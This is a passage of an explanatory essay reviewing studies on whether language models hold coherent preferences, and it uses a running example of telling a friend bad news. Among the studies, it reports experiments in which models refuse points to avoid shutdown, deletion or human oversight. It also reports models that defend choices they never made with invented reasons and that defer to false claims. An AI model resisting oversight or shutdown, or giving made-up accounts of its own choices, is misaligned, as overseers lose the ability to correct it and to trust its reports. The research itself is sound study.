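The equal-noise condition matters because the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets each outcome have its own spread. For example, "tell" could have an average of 3 and a spread of 10, "hint" an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, and "keep quiet" an average of 0 and a spread of 0.1. The probability of choosing "tell" over "hint" would then be 0.60, "hint" over "keep quiet" 1.00, and "tell" over "keep quiet" 0.62. One ranking can therefore produce choices that look as if they came from two outlooks, if the model values telling much less consistently than the other options.

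The example also shows how a model could pass the tests in *Utility Engineering* and still contain two outlooks. The preferences in the example have no cycle, since "tell" beats both other options and "hint" beats "keep quiet". Mazeika and colleagues also measured how accurate their fit was after converting each probability to a win or loss. By that measure, the ranking "tell", "hint", "keep quiet" matches all three comparisons, so the missing 0.4 doesn't affect the score.

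With firm rankings like these, a full cycle needs at least three outlooks. The third, based on a dislike of half-truths, might rank keeping quiet first, telling second and hinting last. If all three have equal weight, telling beats hinting, hinting beats keeping quiet, and keeping quiet beats telling, each two times out of three. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent result together. Chawla and colleagues apply this idea to a single language model, whose apparent incoherence might come from combining several coherent outlooks.

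### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues looked for such patterns by giving four tasks to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on human moral judgement. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters labelling the options.

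The researchers sorted each model's items by average win rate and calculated the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity over all triples. Any finite sample will have some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which a larger gap in average win rate never lowers the chance of winning, simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it, and calculated the shortfall in each. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. It remained so when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so the violations didn't come from pooling different prompts. GPT-OSS 20B even produced a clear cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

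This test rules out a single ranking only if the noise is equal and independent across items, as in the friend example. It also uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores, which Chawla and colleagues justify only when the scores are not too spread out.

They then fitted a mixture model, in which each component k has its own ranking. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the odds of winning a paired contest:

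P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · logistic(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here πₖ is the weight of component k, θᵢₖ is the score that component k gives to item i, and the logistic function turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The term αₖ is the share of component k's choices that are decided by a fair coin toss. The researchers added it because models sometimes output a refusal or a statement that the choice is random. If a coin toss decides 10 per cent of each outlook's choices and the rest always go to the option it scores higher, the probability of "tell" over "keep quiet" is 0.95 under the honesty outlook and 0.05 under the kindness outlook. The overall probability of "tell" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

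To count the components, they used a measure that gives less credit to minor ones:

effective number = exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ )

This equals 1 when one component has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. The 60/40 example gives 1.96. The fitted values are below. An asterisk marks those where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
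|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Human answers | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The answers from six of the seven language models had more than one component on the moral dilemmas, as did the human answers. A mixture with more components can fit the data it was built on better without capturing anything real, so the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted their results. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

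The exact counts are less certain. The researchers allowed at most five components, so 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the limit. In their simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. A high count also doesn't guarantee better prediction. On cities, the mixture improved prediction little or not at all, although four of the seven models had more than two components there.

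The mixture results also don't always match the transitivity test. Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and Gemma 3 12B on both factual tasks each have a single component, but they still violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance allows. Something other than a mix of outlooks must therefore be able to cause violations. Chawla and colleagues mention two possibilities from earlier work on choice. A chooser may compare options on several dimensions at once, or the noise on different items may be correlated. They say their method can't distinguish correlated noise from several outlooks.

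### Are the components outlooks?

A harder problem is that several components also appear on factual questions, where there is nothing to prefer, so their appearance in moral dilemmas doesn't establish competing preferences. Qwen 2.5 14B has 4.48 components on the task about isotopes' half-lives. On cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B has two components that rank Denver third in the country and a larger one that ranks it 41st of the 50, when it is actually 19th.

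Chawla and colleagues answer that components reflect plural values in questions of value, and "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, in questions of fact. That could well be true, but the fitted model can't distinguish the two, because the same formula describes both. The researchers choose the label based on the task. A language model could be persistently confused about particular executives and athletes, just as it is about Denver.

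A better reply is to tell values from confusion by what the components contain. Confusion about Denver moves one city up and down the list, while a value should order many items by something they share, for instance by putting children ahead of executives whoever they are. The human answers to the Moral Machine contain components that order people in this way. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, corresponds to sparing vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, corresponds to sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law.

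The evidence from language models is much weaker. The competing-preferences reading needs at least two recognisable outlooks in the same model, and neither of the two language models whose moral components the paper describes in detail has them. Gemma 4 31B has only one component, which ranks people much as the largest human component does. Gemma 3 12B has two, but neither matches a human outlook. One of them spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

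Chawla and colleagues claim only that the model behaves as if it had preferences. Someone could cite the probes in *Utility Engineering* for a stronger claim, because they read values from a model's activations. But Mazeika and colleagues trained those probes on the values from a single ranking, so the result is not evidence for or against two rankings existing side by side.

### Does one outlook govern a whole reply?

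Even two recognisable outlooks wouldn't explain why a model's reasons match its answers unless the same outlook shaped both the reason and the answer. The mixture study can't show that it did, because the researchers put each comparison in a separate prompt. Their analysis uses only how many times each item beat each other item. Some of the models reasoned before choosing, but the researchers recorded only the choices.

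As the last section explained, a run can acquire an outlook of its own only through the text it produces, but that text may be enough to give it one. Once a reply has opened with a sentence about trust, the model may write the other reasons and the verdict as an honesty-minded author would. The mixture model's random draw of an outlook could then be a random draw of an opening sentence.

Researchers could test this by asking about telling, hinting and keeping quiet in one conversation. In the two-outlook example, if one outlook lasts for the whole conversation, "tell" will beat both alternatives in 60 of 100 conversations. If the model effectively draws a new outlook for each comparison, "tell" will beat both in only 36. A result near 60 would still be ambiguous, because the model's earlier answers are part of the conversation and could make its later answers consistent with them.

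### Signs of conflict inside the model

A model's choices alone can't show whether two values are active at once, so Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked at activations in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They used ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios sorted by ethical theory, and trained a separate linear probe for each theory. They mainly compared the deontological probe, for duties and rules, with the utilitarian probe, for consequences. They applied both to the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

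Each probe gives a probability, p_d or p_u. Its confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 at an even split and 1 at certainty. The researchers scored the conflict between the probes as

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

If the deontological probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarian probe gives 0.1, both have a confidence of 0.8 and the conflict score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the utilitarian probe gives 0.45 instead, its confidence falls to 0.1 and the score to about 0.05. A high score therefore requires high confidence for both probes and a large difference between their outputs.

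The researchers took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, generated ten replies to each at temperature 1.2, and measured how evenly the choices split. They used entropy, which is 0 when all ten replies agree, 0.97 when they split six to four, and 1 when they split five to five. Scenarios with more conflict between the probes had higher entropy in all three models tested.

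| Model | Scenarios | Correlation (r) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

This result fits the competing-preferences reading, which predicts that the model's answers should split more often when rules and consequences favour different answers. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.362 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in entropy. The correlation would probably be smaller across all scenarios, because sampling from the two extremes tends to inflate it.

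Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficult scenarios might both distort the probes' predictions and split the answers, without either causing the other. They did not control for difficulty. After submitting the paper, they also reworded the scenarios and found that the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly, so the probes had partly learned the phrasing of the ETHICS scenarios. In the researchers' favour, the correlation between conflict scores and split answers appears in three families of models. The conflict scores also stayed fairly stable when they retrained the probes for Llama on resampled data, with a correlation of about 0.76, although a probe that relies on phrasing can be stable too.

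Another difficulty is that the two probes were trained on different questions. The deontological prompts gave an excuse and asked whether a scenario should occur. The utilitarian prompts gave two scenarios and asked which was preferable, and a high probability from that probe meant that the first was better. Opposite outputs for the same text may therefore not reflect a disagreement between rules and consequences.

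The study offers some evidence that models represent more than a single scale from good to bad. Probes trained on one moral theory often failed on another. The deontological probe was right 67 per cent of the time on scenarios about virtue, and the probe for commonsense morality was right only 51 per cent of the time on justice, close to chance. Xu and colleagues consider this finding robust. It fits a model with several moral outlooks, although the different question formats could also explain some of the failures.

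### What fluent writing can rule out

Xu and colleagues also note that replies to high-conflict scenarios remained coherent, which they take to rule out general confusion or linguistic failure as the cause of the split.

At a temperature of 1.2, a model can produce garbled text. The researchers extracted an "A" or "B" from each reply by searching for patterns, so garbled replies could have looked like random choices. Coherent replies make that explanation unlikely.

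Fluent replies don't rule out confusion in the sense used here, because a confused model can still give clear reasons for whatever it picks. Suppose the probability of fluent replies is 0.99 if preferences compete and 0.97 if the model is confused. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of competing preferences at 50.5 per cent. Fluent replies could rule out confusion only if confused models rarely gave them, and nothing in the study suggests that this is so.

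"General confusion" might instead mean that the model failed to understand the scenario. A coherent reply that addresses the details of the case is some evidence against that. But a model can understand a question and still have no basis for choosing, like the person offered an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

Xu and colleagues also steered the models along the directions that the probes had found. This changed how often the models chose the option in position A over the one in position B, but did not make their ethical judgements more accurate. If those directions carried ethical views that help decide the answer, steering should have changed the quality of the judgements.

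## The case that split choices are confusion

Suppose the user asks about the friend another 100 times, but lists "keep quiet" before "tell", and the model now answers "keep quiet" in 60 runs. It has favoured the first option equally both times, so the order explains the split without any appeal to honesty or kindness. The case for confusion is strongest when the choice flips because someone swaps the options, rewords the question or slightly changes the stakes, since the model may then have no preference for its reasons to express.

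A real result may be less clear-cut. Suppose the model answers "tell" in 80 per cent of runs when that option comes first and in 40 per cent when it comes second. We can separate a leaning towards "tell" from an order habit by using log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. These are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. If the leaning v and the order habit o simply add up, then

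v + o = 1.39 and v − o = −0.41

which gives v = 0.49 and o = 0.90. Without the habit, the model would answer "tell" about 62 per cent of the time. In the first example v is zero. So an order effect doesn't rule out a preference, and we need to look at what remains after allowing for it. Even then, v might only reflect a habit of writing the word "tell".

### Indifference, uncertainty and instability

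People often use "confusion" to mean three things. A model is indifferent if it rates both options about equally. It is uncertain about the question if the answer depends on something the user left out, such as whether the friend has asked for the truth. Its choices are unstable if they change with features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. The table compares these with a conflict between two strong values.

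| | Swap the order | Slightly improve one option | Supply the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Little change, unless order breaks the tie | The improved option wins | Little change, unless the detail favours one option |
| Uncertainty about the question | Little change | Little change | The choice becomes firm |
| Instability | The odds move and may reverse | Order or wording still matters | Order or wording still matters |
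| Conflict | Little change | The split remains | The split may remain |

An indifferent model has to break the tie somehow, and may do so by picking the first option. So a model whose choice changes with the order of the options could be either indifferent or unstable. Making one option slightly better can distinguish the two. Suppose the user adds that the friend would slightly prefer to hear bad news from someone close. An indifferent model should now answer "tell" in either order, while an unstable one will keep changing its answer with the order. This test works well only if the improvement is large compared with the randomness of sampling.

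Uncertainty about the question can be hard to spot in a model's reasons. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences and asked questions that couldn't be answered from them. Some responses ordered the items by a default rule, and only a few of those called the rule an assumption. The paper also tested adding "if known" to the prompt, or offering the option "there is not enough information to decide". If the model chose that option in many of the friend runs, the 60/40 split would partly reflect guesses about the friend.

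### How much option order matters

Buchanan and Foster tested whether models choose options by the order in which they appear, by offering them two identical investment portfolios. A model without this habit should choose each portfolio half the time. Llama 3.1 8B did best among the base models, scoring 0.836, while Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. Yet the models consistently favoured a portfolio when it offered at least as good a chance as the other of reaching every level of payoff. A model can therefore have a strong order habit and still rank options consistently, and the habit may decide only the close cases.

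Order effects can also be small. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models answered each question 33 times across both orders. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7 per cent of question-model pairs, and being listed first helped an option by only about 2 percentage points.

But a small change in an average can hide many individual changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias, placing each option in each of three positions. Using one fixed arrangement changed the overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and declining on 7.8 per cent of the questions because of position alone. The paper cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's earlier explanation that order matters where a model is uncertain between its leading choices. If they are right,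 an order effect on the friend question would show that the odds were close, but wouldn't explain why they were close.

### A moral stance that depended on the wording

In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer, the one that minimises deaths, less often than a model that reasons before answering. One natural reading is that GPT-4o leaned towards a moral rule against killing.

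In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study and then tried four wordings of the prompt, 100 times each. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no answer. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Wording | GPT-4o, trolley | GPT-4o, footbridge | GPT-4o-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
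| Original | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Full description of the scenario | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99 | 0 | 92 |

GPT-4o's apparent rule against killing disappeared when the prompt asked about permissibility. With the original wording, 14 per cent of its replies were "yes", 17 per cent were "no", and 69 per cent were refusals or gave no clear answer. Two other wordings produced almost unanimous answers. Someone who discarded the refusals and unclear replies to the original wording would see a nearly even split, and might mistake that for a conflict between two moral principles.

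One reply is that an action can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a model with stable values could answer questions about the two differently. GPT-4o-mini fits this on the footbridge problem, where it called pushing permissible but rarely advised it. But Himmelreich also found that this model answered "yes" to the trolley problem even after he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so some of its answers may only reflect a tendency to say "yes".

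This reply doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's change either. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice. But he reports that GPT-4o answered "yes" every time when he replaced only the opening sentence with a full description and kept "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o seems to refuse only when the prompt both asks for advice and mentions a famous puzzle without its details.

GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original trolley prompt also fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, although the company reported the same model version. Himmelreich suggests the company may have changed its safety filters or some other part of the service. Still, GPT-4o never answered "yes" to pushing someone off the footbridge in any of the four wordings, so its unstable answers on one dilemma don't show that it answers every dilemma arbitrarily.

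### Raising the stakes

A preference should respond to how much is at stake. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. The prompt tells it to earn as many as possible. In five versions, picking 3 brings a penalty: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a risk of deletion. The penalty ranges from 0, meaning none, to 10. A sixth version offers the model free time if it picks 2. The researchers ran each level 50 times with eight models, giving 48 combinations of model and version.

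They fitted a logistic regression to see whether the level predicted the choice of 3. They also compared the model's choices at low levels (0 to 5) with those at high levels (6 to 10), using

d = |average at high levels − average at low levels| / pooled spread

A combination counted as a coherent trade-off only if the effect was statistically significant, d was above 0.5, and choices moved in one direction as the level rose, either gradually or in a sharp switch.

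| Pattern | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (large, gradual change) | 1 | 2.1% |
| Threshold (mostly sharp switches) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak (significant, but small or irregular) | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

Only 10.4 per cent of the combinations were therefore coherent. In one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus took the 3 points when the risk of deletion was zero and refused them at every higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk up to level 4 and refused it from level 5. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

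But a model can show "no trade-off" without splitting its choices. In 14 of those 26 combinations, the model's choices didn't vary at all with the penalty, and in another nine they changed by at most 10 percentage points. A model that always followed the instruction to earn points would give the same result. Following an instruction that consistently isn't confusion, though it may not show a preference about the model's own shutdown or deletion.

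The test for coherence is also strict. Sonnet 4.5 went from always to never picking 3 as its capabilities became more restricted, but this counted as weak because the change wasn't in one direction throughout. With 50 runs per level, chance alone can cause a reversal. If the true rate fell from 55 to 50 per cent between two levels, the measured rate would still rise in about 27 per cent of experiments. The capabilities prompt also described its scale as an amount of shutdown time, so some irregular choices may reflect uncertainty about the question.

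The researchers then added a sentence saying this was the final round, and ran each level ten times. The point at which GPT-4o was equally likely to accept or refuse oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82, although the last round of a game gives no obvious reason to mind oversight more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. Confusion as an explanation therefore fits some models better than others.

### Improving one option

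Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a version of the small-improvement test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, the study that fitted a single ranking to models' choices, and rewrote each one at seven levels of quality to form a "ladder". One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt, each lasting ten minutes. They kept 100 ladders after checking that another model could put the levels in order.

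They compared every level with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with both orders equally represented. If pₜ is the share of trials in which a model picks level t over a given alternative, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

When models compared two levels of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. When they compared the levels with fixed alternatives, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 Base, which has had only the first stage of training, to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The study's website, also called *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator. At two points, the model became less likely to choose happiness when the amount on offer increased.

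This is a problem for the view that a model's choices follow a complete ranking of outcomes, but the choices weren't random. A curve fails if it falls from 19 choices out of 20 to 18, and the closest curve that never fell accounted for most of the variation. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted choices they had held back. They measured how often they had predicted a higher probability for a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome than for one in which it didn't. The average was 91.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent after they shuffled the levels.

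A flat curve can also pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from level to level, and only 58.0 per cent of its curves showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Its choices may have changed little because it had firm priorities that a small improvement couldn't overturn, or because it paid little attention to the improvement.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise can't explain the failures, because noise would affect all topics equally. Without reasoning, models passed the test on 38 per cent of curves about personal freedom, 40 per cent about religion and 68 per cent about life and species. But these topics had only three, one and four ladders respectively. Noise also needn't affect topics equally, since it changes close choices more often than easy ones.

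Reasoning before choosing raised the pass rate in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent in the smallest, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Where the rate rose, the reasoning may have revealed a ranking the model already had, or the model may have formed one as it reasoned.

### What entropy can measure

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, divided models' uncertainty into two parts. They gave 32 models self-driving car dilemmas about nine contrasts, such as young against old, with 1,000 scenarios for each. For every scenario they read off p, the probability that the model would choose "Case 1" rather than "Case 2". They measured uncertainty by entropy, as Xu and colleagues did for split answers:

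H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Total entropy is the entropy of the average p across scenarios. Conditional entropy is the average of each scenario's entropy, so it measures the uncertainty left once we know the scenario. Mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy, and measures how much the choice depends on the scenario. Three invented models facing two scenarios show the difference.

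| Model | p in scenario 1 | p in scenario 2 | Total | Conditional | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the scenario | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Undecided each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always picks Case 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These measures can't distinguish conflict from noise, because a 60/40 split on the friend question has the same entropy whichever causes it. A model that always picks the first option also scores as perfectly certain.

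The same arithmetic would be more useful if researchers applied it to different wordings of one question. Suppose the model answers "tell" 95 per cent of the time with one wording and 25 per cent with another. The average is still 60 per cent and total entropy is 0.97, but conditional entropy is 0.55, so mutual information is 0.42. If both wordings gave 60 per cent, mutual information would be zero. The calculation would separate instability across wordings from a split that persists within each wording, but it wouldn't explain why that split persists.

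One of the study's findings favours the view that split choices are confusion. People strongly prefer to save more lives, but are much less sure whether the car should act or do nothing. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions, and confidence varied more between models than between types of dilemma. If conflicting values caused the models' uncertainty, we would expect it to depend more on the dilemma, although the dilemmas people find hard needn't be hard for models.

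Kwon and colleagues also made the models noisier by randomly disabling 5 or 10 per cent of their attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Total entropy and mutual information rose, and most models' choices moved closer to people's. Conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were no less decided about each scenario, although the researchers describe the noise as making them less overconfident.

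### Changing moral frameworks within a reply

Confusion might also show up within a single piece of reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another model divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, such as Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Across three models and 3,596 replies, the theory with the most points changed in 55.4 to 57.7 per cent of moves from one step to the next. Only about one reply in six kept the same leading theory in all four steps.

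Huang and colleagues read this as organised deliberation. In a separate experiment with six models, step-by-step answers matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8 per cent of the time when the models could mix theories, and 53.4 per cent when they had to use one. Linear probes could recover the mix of theories from the activations of two models. On this view, a reply that mentions the friend's trust and then her feelings reflects two real considerations, weighed as a thoughtful person would weigh them.

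On the confusion reading, the model moves through stock arguments without committing to any of them. Persuasion changed the answer in 88.3 per cent of replies whose leading theory shifted at every step, compared with 68.3 per cent of the stable ones. Arbitrary switching would also produce the nearly even spread of points across theories that Huang and colleagues cite as a sign of genuine engagement.

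Neither side can rely much on the switching rate. The prompt included an instruction to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives at the third step, which is where all three models moved towards utilitarianism. The leading theory at each step averaged only about 24 to 29 points across scenarios, when an even division would give each theory 20, so a slight change in scoring could change which theory leads.

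The evidence on whether the switches made sense is contradictory. The scoring model gave replies an average of about 0.19 out of 1 for justified switches. About 17 per cent of replies had no switches and automatically scored 1, so the rest must have averaged only about 0.02. But human annotators endorsed the switches as logical in 94.4 per cent of 90 judgements. Switching also doesn't explain a 60/40 split, because a model can change theories several times in each reply and still reach the same verdict in every run.

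### Framing effects in people, and what remains after controls

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording. It is unsettled whether models' judgements shift more. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that emphasising good or bad outcomes can change the decisions of both people and models. When someone answers a reworded question differently, we don't usually conclude that they have no values.

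This comparison shows that framing effects are compatible with preferences, but it isn't evidence that models have any. With a person, we can usually also look at what they do when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Some people's answers to unfamiliar dilemmas may not express a settled preference either.

Patterns that remain after controls are better evidence against the view that split choices are confusion. For example, Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity that persisted with wording and order fixed. But these violations also appeared on factual questions, so they don't necessarily come from values.

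In the friend's case, a researcher could estimate the leaning v in 20 wordings, each tested with the options in both orders. If v kept the same sign and roughly the same size throughout, confusion would be a poor explanation, although the model might be leaning towards what the user seems to want.

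## The case that the reasons are made up after the choice

Confusion could explain why the model's answers about the friend split 60 to 40, but not why each answer comes with a paragraph about honesty or kindness that supports it. On the rationalization reading, the model writes that paragraph to fit an answer it already has. Psychologists made a similar claim about people long ago, and researchers have adapted one of their best-known experiments to test language models.

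### People who defend choices they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their own responses. In one experiment, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Instead, they described differences between the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people in this situation infer a plausible cause for their response, much as an outside observer would. Critics still dispute the general conclusion, faulting the statistics in some of the related experiments and arguing that people do sometimes have access to the causes of their behaviour.

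The people in the stockings experiment were explaining a choice they had made, but people also explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the faces, then asked participants why they had chosen the one they had actually rejected. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for preferring the rejected face, an effect that Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness.

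According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations didn't differ from ordinary ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants hadn't simply been afraid to mention anything odd.

Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of choice. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just tasted or smelled. Wu tested 50 people comparing replies written by AI. After some choices, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. The figure for moral questions below comes from Wu's summary.

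| What people chose between | Share of swaps they noticed |
|---|---|
| Faces | 13% |
| Jams and teas | No more than a third |
| Moral attitudes | 33–50% |
| Replies written by AI | 9% |

The experiments show that people can give a fluent, confident reason for a choice they never made, and that listeners can't tell it from a reason for a choice they did make. They don't show that someone who makes up a reason has no preference. These people did have preferences, since they had picked one option over the other moments earlier.

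Wu also compared each explanation with both replies. Some participants praised features of the swapped-in reply. Others missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, so an explanation of the wrong choice can still reflect the real one.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then tried this on fifteen models. Each model compared two replies, picked one and explained why. The experimenter then responded as if it had picked the other one and asked what made that reply stronger. In the friend's case, the model would answer "tell" and the user would respond, "Great, so you think I should keep quiet. Why is that better?"

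Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. So most models corrected the experimenter far more reliably than people noticed a swap. But the comparison isn't fair, because each model could reread its original answer in the conversation, while Wu's human participants had no such record in front of them.

In a second version, the model's first answer was only a label, such as "B", without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Wu takes this as a sign that these models had been matching text rather than monitoring their own choices. But the label still contradicted the experimenter's claim, so the models may also have been deferring to the experimenter. When the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply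 was much better, thirteen models deferred at a median rate of 91.4 per cent.

In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 rationalized a choice it hadn't made. It had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen Response B. After the experimenter thanked it for preferring A, it praised A as clear and relevant and criticised B for going off on a tangent. This was the only one of the pilot's 100 trials in which the model accepted the false claim about its choice, so it shows only that the model can rationalize this way.

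Wu also reports that models gave in more often when their first preference was weak. Wu counts a preference as weak if the model had disagreed with the human annotators, which isn't the same as being undecided. A better measure of weakness would be how often the model picked the same reply when asked again.

### Inserting the answer

A stricter test replaces the model's original answer by prefilling, which means the researcher writes an answer into the model's reply as if the model had generated it. As an earlier section explained, the model should defend an inserted "keep quiet" as readily as one it generated itself.

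In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey prefilled a model's reply with an unrelated word that it would hardly ever have given, then asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model tended to call the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a vector for the word to the model's activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and made up a reason for it.

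The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's response must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This complicates the rationalization reading. The model did invent its reason, since the experimenter had inserted the word, but it used more than the finished text to decide whether to defend the word. This would probably make no difference in the friend's case. The model answers "keep quiet" in 40 runs out of 100 anyway, so an inserted "keep quiet" wouldn't look out of place.

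A model may object to an inserted word without detecting that someone inserted it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a test that replaces a word throughout a model's own reply and lets the model continue. The scoring separates remarks that a word is strange, which a model could also make about anyone's typing error, from explicit statements that someone substituted the word.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a case where we can be sure the model had no earlier choice to report. He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same internal state, so any secret choice would have been the same in every run. When he later asked which option the model had picked, the answers were spread across all ten.

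Once a sampled answer was in the conversation, the model's later answers followed it in about 99 per cent of cases, and its explanations followed it too. A model that explains why it secretly picked option 7 is describing a choice it didn't make until it wrote the number. The explanation may still be right except about when the choice happened, because something in the model made 7 more or less likely than 3.

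The same thing can happen with an answer that the model gives a lower probability than the alternative. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models answered factual questions about a log they had just read. In the cases where the sampling software left the false answer available, about one sampled reply in five was false, even though the models sometimes gave the true answer a higher probability. A model that went on to justify a false reply after giving the true answer a higher probability would be defending its second choice. This happens in every "keep quiet" run in the friend's example.

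Models also seem to treat an answer differently when they take it to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick with it more than it should. This bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model of similar size. So a model may defend an answer it first picked at random, simply because the answer is labeled as its own.

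### The same answer to opposite questions

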